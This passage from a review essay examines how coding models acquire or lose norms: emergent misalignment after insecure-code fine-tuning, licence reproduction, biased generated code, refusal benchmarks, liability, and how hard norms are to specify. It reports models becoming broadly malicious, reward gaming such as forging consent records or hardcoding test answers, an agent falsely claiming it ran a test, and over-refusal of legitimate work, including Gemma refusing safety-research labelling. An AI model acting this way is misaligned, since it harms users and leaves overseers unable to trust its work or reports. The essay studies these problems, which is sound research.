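| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

Training on ordinary chat afterwards worked far better than mixing it in. The remaining 0.41% is about one answer in 240, and Dubiński and colleagues' warning about false confidence applies much more strongly to the mixed data. But a coding agent would often encounter the Python format that acts as a trigger, because it works constantly with templates and code. A test made up of conversational questions would therefore leave out the setting where this problem is worst.

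Inoculation created new triggers for unwanted behaviour. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious assistant" line behaved well without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation). But a harmless system prompt, such as one asking the model to be truthful, could bring the misalignment back. In another experiment, the researchers inoculated models against adopting a notorious dictator's identity. Telling these models never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes caused them to adopt that identity, an effect a trainer would have struggled to predict.

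Anthropic's method may be safer than these experiments suggest, for two reasons. First, the model presumably learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested it with the inoculation line restored. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own trivia answers and 21.6% if another model had written them. Second, the model reasons in writing before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on answers that included such reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. However, these results all come from fine-tuning, and the researchers didn't test reinforcement learning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a variant of inoculation intended to leave narrower triggers.

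### Why would a coding habit spread?

The best-known explanation is that models learn many characters, or personas, from the text they are first trained on. A malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to give insecure code without warning, so training on such code strengthens the malicious persona, which then affects other answers.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct patterns, then looked for those that had become more active after bad fine-tuning. The most influential pattern is normally active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. It also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, which was too little for the standard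 questions to reveal any misalignment.

This shows that the pattern can produce the behaviour, but not that training has to work through it. Nadaf tested that more directly by identifying a group of persona-related patterns before any bad training and blocking them throughout the training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random group of the same size changed nothing. But the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have prevented the learning itself, not just its effect on other behaviour.

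Some findings fit the persona account badly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with answers that only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model detects ill intent even in these answers, but that explanation stretches the idea of a malicious persona a long way.

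A persona account also has to explain why the model becomes malicious in general, and not only when it writes code. Evans argues that nothing in the data discourages the general change, because every example is bad. This fits the results for mixed data well. When the data also includes ordinary chat, the model is trained to behave well in conversation, and the misbehaviour is confined to prompts that look like code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a related argument, that a general shift is more stable than a narrow one and fits the training data better.

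According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Minegishi and colleagues think the spread may be a side effect of how models store information. A model represents more concepts than it has separate directions for, so the concepts overlap, and strengthening one can strengthen its neighbours. Nadaf tested a broader version of this idea by dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects. This produced more misalignment than the combined side effects of training on each subject separately could explain, which supports the view that the model treats bad answers as evidence about who is giving them. But on that view the class dataset should have been much less harmful, and in the same Qwen model it wasn't.

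The effect may also depend on how long the model is trained. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code for 8 steps instead of 40 learned the task and remained aligned. Evans describes a more gradual process, in which misaligned answers and insecure code increased together and a difference from secure-code training appeared very early. Stopping early may therefore help, but there may be no stopping point that is safe for every model.

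These disagreements are hard to settle because each team uses its own models, data and tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) makes this point and concludes that the cause remains unresolved. The persona account has the most direct experimental support, but it doesn't yet predict which datasets will cause the problem.

### Do good coding habits spread too?

Training on good code can undo some of the damage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model, which had become misaligned after training on insecure code, on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had reduced the wider misbehaviour more than the habit of writing insecure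 code.

Such quick repairs may be less effective than they appear. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to realign a model almost at once, but differences in the length of the training answers explained most of the effect. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

The closest evidence that good habits spread in their own right comes from outside programming. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) started with a model trained to be helpful but not safe, and fine-tuned it on answers that followed a written set of principles. The model became safer even on categories of harm left out of the training data.

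Training GPT-4o on secure code didn't make it misaligned, but that experiment couldn't have shown much improvement either, because the original model already gave almost no misaligned answers. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to train an ordinary code model only on secure code and accurate progress reports, then check whether it also became more candid about, say, a medical question it couldn't answer.

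## Can training cover licences, bias, harmful requests and responsibility?

Training clearly affects whether a model helps with harmful requests. It could probably also teach models to name licences and avoid discriminatory code, because a program can check for both. So far, though, researchers have mostly tried filters, prompts and repairs rather than training. An agent can learn to disclose its part in the work, but that doesn't settle who has to pay when the work fails.

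### Naming the licence

Most open-source licences let anyone reuse the code on conditions. Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, mainly require credit and a note of any changes. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. A model might write a routine that generates random codes for password-reset links and matches one in a GPL project almost word for word. A company that sells software containing the routine could face a demand to publish its own source code or remove the routine, even if it never knew the licence applied.

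In *LiCoEval* (2024), Xu, Gao and colleagues point out that reproducing open-source code is not wrong in itself, since open-source authors want people to reuse their work. They criticise the earlier *CodeIPPrompt* (2023) for assuming that models should never output licensed code. They instead test whether a model can name the licence of code it has closely reproduced.

They first had to distinguish copying from coincidence. They took a model whose training data is public and gave it the openings of 10,000 functions from that data and 10,000 functions it had never seen. The model wrote the rest. The researchers then settled on four conditions that together indicate copying:

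- The original function body has more than ten lines.
- Its complexity score, which counts independent paths through the code, is above 3.
- The two versions have a text similarity above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- At least one comment is identical.

Only 24 completions met all four criteria, and all of them came from the training data. In a fresh sample with a second model added, 33 met the criteria, and these also all came from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers, who didn't know where the code came from, ruled out independent creation for an average of 32 of the 33. The standard rarely flags independently created code as copied, but it will miss a copy whose comments have changed, so the rates below are minimums.

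The benchmark itself has 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files that state their licence at the top. If a model's version meets the standard, the researchers ask the model for the licence. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

| Model | Functions closely reproduced | Correct licence, permissive code | Correct licence, copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.2%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
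| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.0%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.1%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.9%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.5%) | 95% of 20 | no cases |

Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out admissions of copyleft code, but a simpler explanation may be that the models guess a common licence. Apache 2.0 covers 84% of the benchmark's permissive functions, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would do about as well as GPT-4o on permissive code and get every copyleft case wrong. The copyleft results also rest on only 25 cases across all 14 models.

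The models reproduced copyleft functions about a sixth as often as permissive ones, probably because many developers keep copyleft code out of the training data. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes The Stack, a public dataset whose creators selected 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code from more than 102 terabytes. Such filters miss some copyleft code because people repost code under the wrong licence and a single file's licence can differ from its project's. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) describes how GitHub Copilot also searches public code for matches to its output and blocks output that matches.

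In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), ChatGPT's versions of copyleft Java methods mostly differed a lot from the originals, but they were closer when the prompt included surrounding code. This could matter for coding agents, which read whole projects. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tests agents' use of images and similar content, not code licences. Agents designing websites, merchandise and pitch decks sometimes chose copyrighted material when public-domain alternatives were available, and open-weight models did so more often under simulated time pressure.

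None of these studies trained a model to name licences. Xu and colleagues suggest putting the licence notice after the code in training data, so that the model learns to predict the notice from the code. Their benchmark could also supply a verifiable reward, because a program can compare the model's answer with the file's header. But if most files carry the same licence, the reward would mainly teach the model to guess that licence.

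Looking up the source of generated code is probably safer than relying on the model's memory. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the 100 stored snippets most similar to the generated code, then ranks them by the exact fragments they share with it. On pieces of 60 tokens or more, it beat a standard plagiarism detector by up to 5.4%. The search covered at most 100,000 snippets, while real training sets contain billions, and the method works only if the model's maker gives access to the training data.

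### Decisions that depend on sex or race

A generated function can discriminate in a single line. This one decides whether to approve a loan:

```python
def approve_loan(applicant):
    score = 0
    if applicant.savings >= 5000:
        score += 2
    if applicant.years_employed >= 2:
        score += 1
    if applicant.sex == "male":
        score += 1
    return score >= 3
```

A man with 5,000 in savings and one year in his job scores 3 and gets the loan, while a woman with the same record scores 2 and doesn't. A similar line of code about race would have the same effect. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because the function approves anyone with both savings and experience and rejects anyone with neither.

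To find such rules, researchers often run the function on people who differ in only one respect and compare the results. This test doesn't catch indirect discrimination, such as a rule about postcodes that mostly excludes one ethnic group.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first measurements of social bias in generated code in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*. They showed models two finished functions for picking out cars and apples, followed by the first line of a function such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. A classifier trained on human labels rated 83% of the completions from Codex, the model behind the early Copilot, as biased, but only 9% of those from the smallest model tested. The researchers concluded that larger models learn more bias. However, there is hardly any unprejudiced way to finish that function, and the smallest model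 was also much worse at programming, so the scores may partly measure how well a model continues a pattern.

Later tests use more realistic requests. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FairCoder*, asked 11 models for functions that score job candidates, college applicants and patients. The models were more even-handed about sex and race than about less studied attributes. For example, most favoured college applicants with rich or highly educated parents. Nine of the 11 scored worse on fairness when they wrote test cases than when they wrote functions. The models often invented a Black man when asked for a test case of someone at high risk of HIV.

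*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on 343 tasks. Depending on the model, between 28% and 61% of the working programs treated otherwise identical people differently. These totals include decisions based on education and employment status, which many people would accept in some settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst of the four, the figures were 21% for gender and 19% for race.

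The cut-off for calling a function biased also affects the results. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) tested credit-risk functions from GPT-4o and Gemini. They counted a function as biased if changing one attribute, such as sex, altered the outcome for more than 10% of people. They acknowledge that this threshold has no theoretical basis. A function that altered the outcome for 9% of people would pass, but a lender using it would still be discriminating. Bias remained common after four remedies, including worked examples and a team of agents that reviewed the code.

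Researchers disagree about whether having a model reason first reduces bias in its code. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, found that reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40% across nine open models, but code quality, as scored by the style checker Pylint, fell from 0.72 to 0.59. Their detector looks for explicit rules that add or subtract points for a group, so some of the improvement could come from programs that contain less logic overall. When Rabbi and colleagues told models to think step by step and ensure fairness, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of biased programs rose from 61% to 73%. The mention of fairness, which Sun's prompts left out, may have drawn attention to the sensitive attributes, but the two teams also used different models.

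Repairs worked better than either kind of prompt. Rabbi's system reduced bias by 65%. Before any agent writes code, one agent lists the attributes a task requires and bars all others, and later agents check the code against that list. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by 84% on average, with little loss of quality, by detecting biased reasoning and rewriting it before the model writes the program.

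Much less work has been done on training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into a reward model and proves that the fairness carries over to the model trained with it, but it concerns language models in general. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Code Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2024) adjusts a model's parameters so that its use of "he" and "she" matches the actual share of men and women in each profession. That would be the wrong target for a hiring function, which should ignore sex.

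Code seems well suited to training against bias, because a trainer can change a loan applicant's sex, run the function again and penalise any difference in the result. But a function that rejects everyone would get full marks, much as code that does nothing passes a vulnerability scan, so this reward would have to be combined with tests of whether the right people get loans.

### When a model should refuse

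Some requests are harmful no matter how well the model writes the code. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 such requests by hand for *Code Red!* and sent them to 70 models.

| Category | Requests | Examples | Most common responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 165 | generating product keys, removing watermarks | harmless information |
| Malware | 155 | ransomware, keyloggers, botnets | refusals and warnings |
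| Unfair or dangerous uses | 189 | biased code, phishing, attacks on AI models | harmless information, by a small margin |

The researchers sorted responses into four types: a refusal, harmless information, an answer with a warning, and a plain answer. Three of them labelled 1,000 responses, and a classifier trained on those labels classified the rest. They counted an answer with a warning as harmful because the user still gets the code and the warning only shifts responsibility to the user.

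Models specialised for code were no safer than general ones. The three in the study ranked 20th, 49th and 62nd, counting from the fewest plain answers. Larger models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.27) and may be due to safety training, since companies that can afford large models can also afford more of it. The study left out expensive models, and all the models it tested are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

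Models whose makers removed refusals from the fine-tuning data provide the clearest evidence that training matters. In most cases they were more harmful than the models they were built from, though they still gave warnings and harmless alternatives fairly often. Fine-tuning can therefore easily weaken the norm against helping with harmful requests. For future work, Al-Kaswan and colleagues propose fine-tuning on good responses to their requests.

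The study can't show how much refusals hinder legitimate work, because the researchers deliberately discarded requests that could have a legitimate purpose. A model that refused every request, even one for a sorting function, would get a perfect score. Yet many real requests are ambiguous. IT departments repair staff computers with remote-access tools similar to those criminals use to spy on people, and security teams write attacks to test their own systems.

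The researchers ran into this problem when they tried using language models to label the responses. Google's Gemma 2 models refused to classify some of the harmful material, although the purpose was safety research.

Even a fairly accurate model can refuse more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests for a remote-access tool come from criminals, and a model refuses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It refuses 45 criminals and 95 legitimate users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the tool could do and how easily the criminals could get it elsewhere. To train for this balance, developers need pairs of requests for similar code with different purposes, and a penalty for refusing the legitimate one.

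### Who answers for the code?

The Linux kernel project accepts patches written with AI help. Its guidelines call for an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and the model version. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Only a person may add this line, not an AI agent, and that person must review the patch and take full responsibility for it.

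Training can cover the agent's part of this rule. An agent that adapts a routine from another project while writing a driver can learn to add the "Assisted-by" line, name the other project and list the tests it ran, and a program can check much of this. The agent could also type a sign-off in the developer's name, but that would conceal that nobody had reviewed the patch. QEMU, a project that makes computer emulation software, was stricter in 2025 and declined all AI-generated contributions because contributors may be unable to certify where a model's output came from.

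Good records help establish what happened, but contracts and the law determine who is liable. Suppose a clinic's password-reset page exposes patients' accounts. The agent's log might show that it warned about guessable links and the developer told it to carry on, or that it claimed to have run a security test it hadn't. Either fact could change the outcome of a lawsuit, but the rules for deciding whether the developer, the web firm, the clinic or the model's maker pays would be the same without a log. Contracts can also move a cost from one party to another without any change to the model. In 2023, Microsoft took on such a cost by promising to defend paying Copilot customers against copyright claims if they kept its filters on.

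The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

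The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but a breach of privacy or an act of discrimination isn't enough by itself for a claim. The clinic's patients and the woman refused a loan would therefore usually have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection and equal treatment. The directive's preamble excludes "mere source code" from the definition of a product, so it is unclear whether a company that supplies a code model counts as the maker of a component when the model's output becomes part of someone else's program.

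The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on whoever sells a digital product under their own name, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Since 11 September 2026, these manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties, including secure design and care in choosing third-party components, start on 11 December 2027. An agent that records which components it added would make these duties easier to meet, but the manufacturer would still be responsible for them.

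There is a good case that model makers should bear more of the liability. A maker can correct a recurring flaw once for all its users, who would otherwise each have to find it themselves. Many wouldn't find it, since even developers asked to judge security usually miss vulnerabilities. The case is stronger for licences, because often only the maker knows what was in the training data. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue AI providers who were at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

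The main objection is that a maker doesn't know how people will use the code. A guessable link may be harmless in a prototype but disastrous at a clinic, and only the people who deploy the code know where it will be used. Makers who feared lawsuits might also make their models refuse more of the legitimate security work described above. A reasonable compromise would hold makers liable for flaws that their models repeat across many users' projects, because makers can detect those flaws and train against them. The people who deploy the code would be liable for using it for unsuitable purposes.

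## Why are coding norms hard to specify?

People usually state a coding norm in one short sentence and trust the reader to know when it applies. An automatic check can't decide that for itself, and people who label training examples need some rule for the hard cases, so somebody has to spell the norm out. Each spelled-out version tends to allow some harmful code and forbid some harmless code.

### Turning one sentence into a check

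Take the norm "do not delete user data without consent". Suppose a company runs a website where customers store documents, and its disk is nearly full. A developer asks a coding agent for a script that clears old files, and the agent writes this:

```python
import time
from pathlib import Path

cutoff = time.time() - 90 * 24 * 60 * 60
for file in Path("/srv/uploads").rglob("*"):
    if file.is_file() and file.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
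        file.unlink()
```

The script uses `unlink` to permanently delete every file in the uploads folder that has been unchanged for 90 days. This plainly breaks the norm, so a rule should catch it.

The simplest rule for deleting files is to ask the user first. A program can check this by looking for a confirmation prompt before every delete command. But the rule forbids scripts that delete files unattended, even if they only clear temporary files. It also lets a developer destroy customers' documents by pressing Y, because it only requires confirmation from the person running the script.

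The rule could instead specify whose consent is needed: *do not delete a file that a customer uploaded unless that customer has agreed*. The script now has to look up each file's owner and find a record of consent, and temporary files are no longer a problem. However, a check that searches for delete commands misses other ways to lose a file, such as overwriting it with an empty one or removing the database entry that records its location.

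A better rule describes the result: *after the script runs, every customer can still open their files, unless they agreed to the deletion*. A program can test this by creating sample customers and files, running the script, and trying to open each file as its owner. But the rule forbids some deletions that the company may be obliged to make. European data protection law generally prohibits organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and a customer who left six years ago may never answer a request for consent. The rule also allows deletions when the only record of consent is a box the company had ticked in advance.

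A fourth version might read: *the company may delete a customer's file if the owner actively chose to allow it, or if a published storage period has ended and the owner had 30 days' notice*. This version would be useful in practice but still has gaps. It doesn't cover a document that two customers share when only one has agreed, or a court order to preserve evidence. It forbids removing a malicious file immediately. A script could pass the check by writing the missing consent records itself. And a script written to free space when the disk fills up may free none that day if it obeys the rule.

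### Five difficulties

The request left out much of the information needed to apply the rule. The developer didn't mention who owned the files, what the company had promised the owners, or whether backups existed. An agent can find some of this in the code, but a promise in a customer's contract is probably stored somewhere else. OpenAI expects agents to fill in such details on their own while carefully controlling the side effects of their actions, which is hard if the agent can't see who would be affected.

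Competent developers would also write different rules. One might move old documents to a holding folder for a month, another might argue that keeping unwanted documents is a privacy risk, and a third might buy a bigger disk. Maintainers of the same project also disagree about finished patches. If trainers settle such cases by majority vote, the model learns the majority's policy, and the training labels no longer show the disagreement.

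Norms can conflict even when everyone accepts them. For example, keeping customers' documents conflicts with limiting how long the company holds personal data, and if the documents fill the disk, that may stop every customer from saving new work. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that fine-tuning gives models habits but not a reliable ability to work out which norm should prevail. If he is right, training a model separately on "preserve data" and "respect privacy" won't teach it whether to delete the documents in a six-year-old account.

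A program can measure only a stand-in for consent, such as a row in a database. If the fourth rule were used as a training reward, a script that forges customers' answers would get the same score as one that asks them. Code that passes tests by storing the expected answers poses the same problem. The trainer can forbid the script from writing consent records, but the model may find other loopholes.

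Standards also change. A storage period of 90 days may suit a site for sharing holiday photos and become reckless once clinics start using the site for patient records. AI companies' own rules change quickly too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a revision of the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, on 18 August 2026, and another followed on 29 October. Editing a document takes minutes, but a model trained on the old version keeps behaving as before until someone retrains it or puts the new rule in its prompt.

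### What the AI companies' documents require

OpenAI built the October revision around five values for its models: serving what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The clearing script is one such situation, because the developer gave no instruction about the customers.

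Under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI has the most authority, followed by developers and then users. A "developer" here is someone who builds a product on the model, so a programmer who uses a coding agent counts as a user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found this order fundamentally unchanged. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and neither developers nor users can override them. Users can override user-level principles explicitly, while guidelines are weak defaults that context alone may override.

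In a change that bears directly on the script, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level, so users can now waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A related rule that stays at root level requires the model to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The rule is sensible for coding agents because a practice server and a live one can look identical from the command line.

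Under the revised Spec, the model should also follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and check with the person when they might not endorse it on reflection. An agent following this guidance would ask the developer about the customers before running the script. OpenAI (2025) had already illustrated this danger in an earlier version of the Spec, with the example of an assistant that misreads a request and deletes all the files.

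OpenAI has become less specific about matters of taste, such as style. In the first version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) reserved fixed rules for high-stakes cases. For other cases, such as a request for code with no guidance on style, it used defaults that developers and users could override. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, OpenAI has since removed most detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely.

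Anthropic's constitution has a similar order of authority, with Anthropic first, then operators (businesses that build on its models), then users, who keep some protections that operators can't remove. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, it relies more on judgment than on rules. Askell and Carlsmith ask for special caution before destructive actions in autonomous work, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec, which he describes as a set of principles and rules of action, with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the difference may have grown.

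Under both approaches, the advice for the clearing script is to stop and ask. Neither document defines user data or consent in the detail that the fourth rule needed. Neither order of authority includes the customers, so their protection also depends on more general duties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's value of care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Somebody else therefore has to specify those norms.

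Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to decide hard cases. Publishing the Model Spec also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the document.

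### Professional codes and project files

The best-known professional code for programmers is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code, last revised in 2018. Under the code, the unjustified destruction of information is a harm, and organisations should define how long they keep personal data and tell the people concerned. This covers the clearing script, but it is hard to decide which deletions are unjustified.

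*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. One group was told to consider the ACM code, and a control group was not. The instruction had no observed effect on their answers.

With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and people may answer a questionnaire differently from how they act at work. Many participants may already have agreed with the code, in which case reading it gave them nothing new. Training changes a model far more than one reading changes a person, so the result doesn't show that training a model on the code would fail. But a model would still get no more help with the details from a general principle than a developer does.

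Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are much more specific. They sit in a project's main folder, and the agent's software adds their text to the prompt. The company in the example could write, "Never delete anything in `/srv/uploads`. Move it to `/srv/holding` and tell the operations team." *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes the growing use of such files to align agents with a project's norms. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

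In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the files help agents complete tasks. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files. AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and by 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones in a direct comparison. AI-written files raised costs by 20% to 23% on average, and developers' files by up to 19%, partly because the agents explored and tested more.

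Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, and could rule out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. When the agents failed, it was mostly because they designed or connected features badly, which background information couldn't fix. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites Gloaguen's study as evidence that context files generally reduce success, but the study's current version doesn't support that.

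Test results are a poor measure of how well a file meant to state norms works. An instruction to move old uploads to a holding folder should change what the agent does to customers' documents, but it may not affect the tests. The evidence on whether agents follow what these files say is more encouraging. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it.

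This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that broken constraints were the most common type of breakdown in developers' sessions, because their figure is a share of the breakdowns and doesn't show how often agents disobey. An instruction to use a particular tool is also probably easier to obey than a prohibition that has to hold through a long session. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for practices an agent wouldn't otherwise expect, and that developers should leave out whatever the project already documents. They didn't test security or any ethical norm.

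### Turning choices into written rules

Developers often recognise code they dislike more easily than they can state a rule against it. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, propose a way to derive the rule from their choices. The method uses about 20 preference pairs and doesn't change the code model's parameters:

1. A language model reads the pairs and proposes principles that would explain why each preferred answer is better.
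2. A program groups similar principles and removes duplicates.
3. A judge model checks the principles on other pairs, and the program ranks them by how often they apply and how accurately they predict the preferred answer.
4. Another model combines the best ones into an instruction of 150 to 300 words, which goes in front of every request.

The researchers tested this on Qwen 2.5 32B and compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 1,000 pairs, 50 times as many. For each of seven datasets, a judge model compared the answers to about 100 new requests. These are the results for the two datasets about code, with ties left out:

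| Comparison | Correct code against code with planted bugs | Secure code against vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction preferred to DPO | 82% | 73% |
| Written instruction preferred to the unchanged model | 71% | 73% |
| DPO preferred to the unchanged model | 67% | 68% |

The instruction won with a small fraction of the data, which is impressive if the judge was right. But nobody ran or attacked the programs, and no people rated them. In a separate check on the security pairs, a judge picked the preferred program only 45% of the time without the written principles, which is no better than guessing, and 67% of the time with them. The paper implies that the same judge scored the main comparison. If so, the 73% is weak evidence that the instruction made code more secure.

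DPO is also a weak baseline for security, as Yin and colleagues found, and Krishnan and colleagues ran it in only one way. For each dataset, they report the best of three proposing models, which they chose after seeing the results. The other two scored 64% and 70% against DPO on security and 70% and 72% on the planted bugs, so choosing the best model affects the size of the advantage but not its direction.

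### A readable rule or a learned score?

The instruction the method produced for the planted-bug dataset shows why a readable rule is useful. It calls for descriptive names, correct types and arguments in the right order, which most developers would accept. It also calls for keywords and comparison operators without typos, and it mentions correcting scanned text. These requirements probably reflect the planted bugs and a few unusual examples among the 20 pairs more than what developers generally want.

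The same instruction asks for comprehensive comments that explain every block of code. Cursor and GitHub both had to train their models to stop writing excessive comments, so their engineers would probably delete that sentence. If a reward model had the same preference, they might never discover it, and correcting it would take new preference pairs and more training. A written rule is also easier to dispute, because a customer's lawyer can object to a specific term, such as a 30-day notice period, but can't do much with a score of 0.7.

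But a readable rule doesn't reliably reveal how the model will behave. In an early test with a different judge, Krishnan and colleagues found that the same security principles beat DPO in 65% of comparisons when written as a paragraph describing an expert programmer, but in only 35% when written as a numbered list. The researchers warn that people may treat written rules as guarantees even when the model doesn't follow them consistently. They also expect plain text to be easier to defeat than training, for example by hiding contrary instructions in material the model reads.

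Some preferences can't be described in a paragraph. On a dataset of general requests for help, the instruction beat the unchanged model in only 55% of comparisons, which could be chance, while DPO won 70%. A learned score can reflect patterns that nobody has put into words and can express degrees. For instance, Themis scores the readability of a program, and a written rule for that would be vague or run to many pages.

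It therefore seems best to write down rules about who may do what to whom, such as the rule about customers' documents, and to use learned scores for matters of degree. Trainers can also combine the two by having a judge apply the written rules when it labels preference pairs. The trained model would then need no extra text in each prompt, and people could still read and dispute the rules behind the labels.

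### Whose values do the models express?

If people find norms hard to write, a company may be tempted to let a model write them. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) examined the values that models would bring to that job. They gave models the questions from a 2022 survey on responsible AI, answered by a representative sample of the US public and 140 people who work on AI.

The main analysis covers eight models from 2024 and early 2025. When asked to choose the five most important of twelve values, the models collectively picked the same five as the AI practitioners: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's top five included performance instead of fairness. The models then rated values in four settings (medicine, banking, marketing and streaming) and decided which should take priority when two conflicted. The table gives average rank correlations,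 calculated from the published figures for each model.

| Task | With the US public | With AI practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most important values | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Rating values in a particular setting | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Deciding between conflicting values | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Yamani and colleagues conclude that the models are generally closer to practitioners than to the public. This difference is clear for the abstract question but almost disappears once the question includes a setting or a conflict. The public and the practitioners also largely agreed about conflicts. People may therefore disagree less about particular cases than about values in general.

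The researchers added their own task, in which the models ranked concrete requirements for four systems, including a glucose monitor and a predictor of credit card defaults. Performance came first or second in every setting except banking, although the models had usually favoured privacy and fairness over performance when asked directly. The requirements were artificial, and the models and the survey are both old, so the exact rankings matter little now. But a model's answers about values in general may not predict its decisions, so a company that wants a model to label preference pairs should test it on cases like the clearing script.

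### Shared rules or each project's own?

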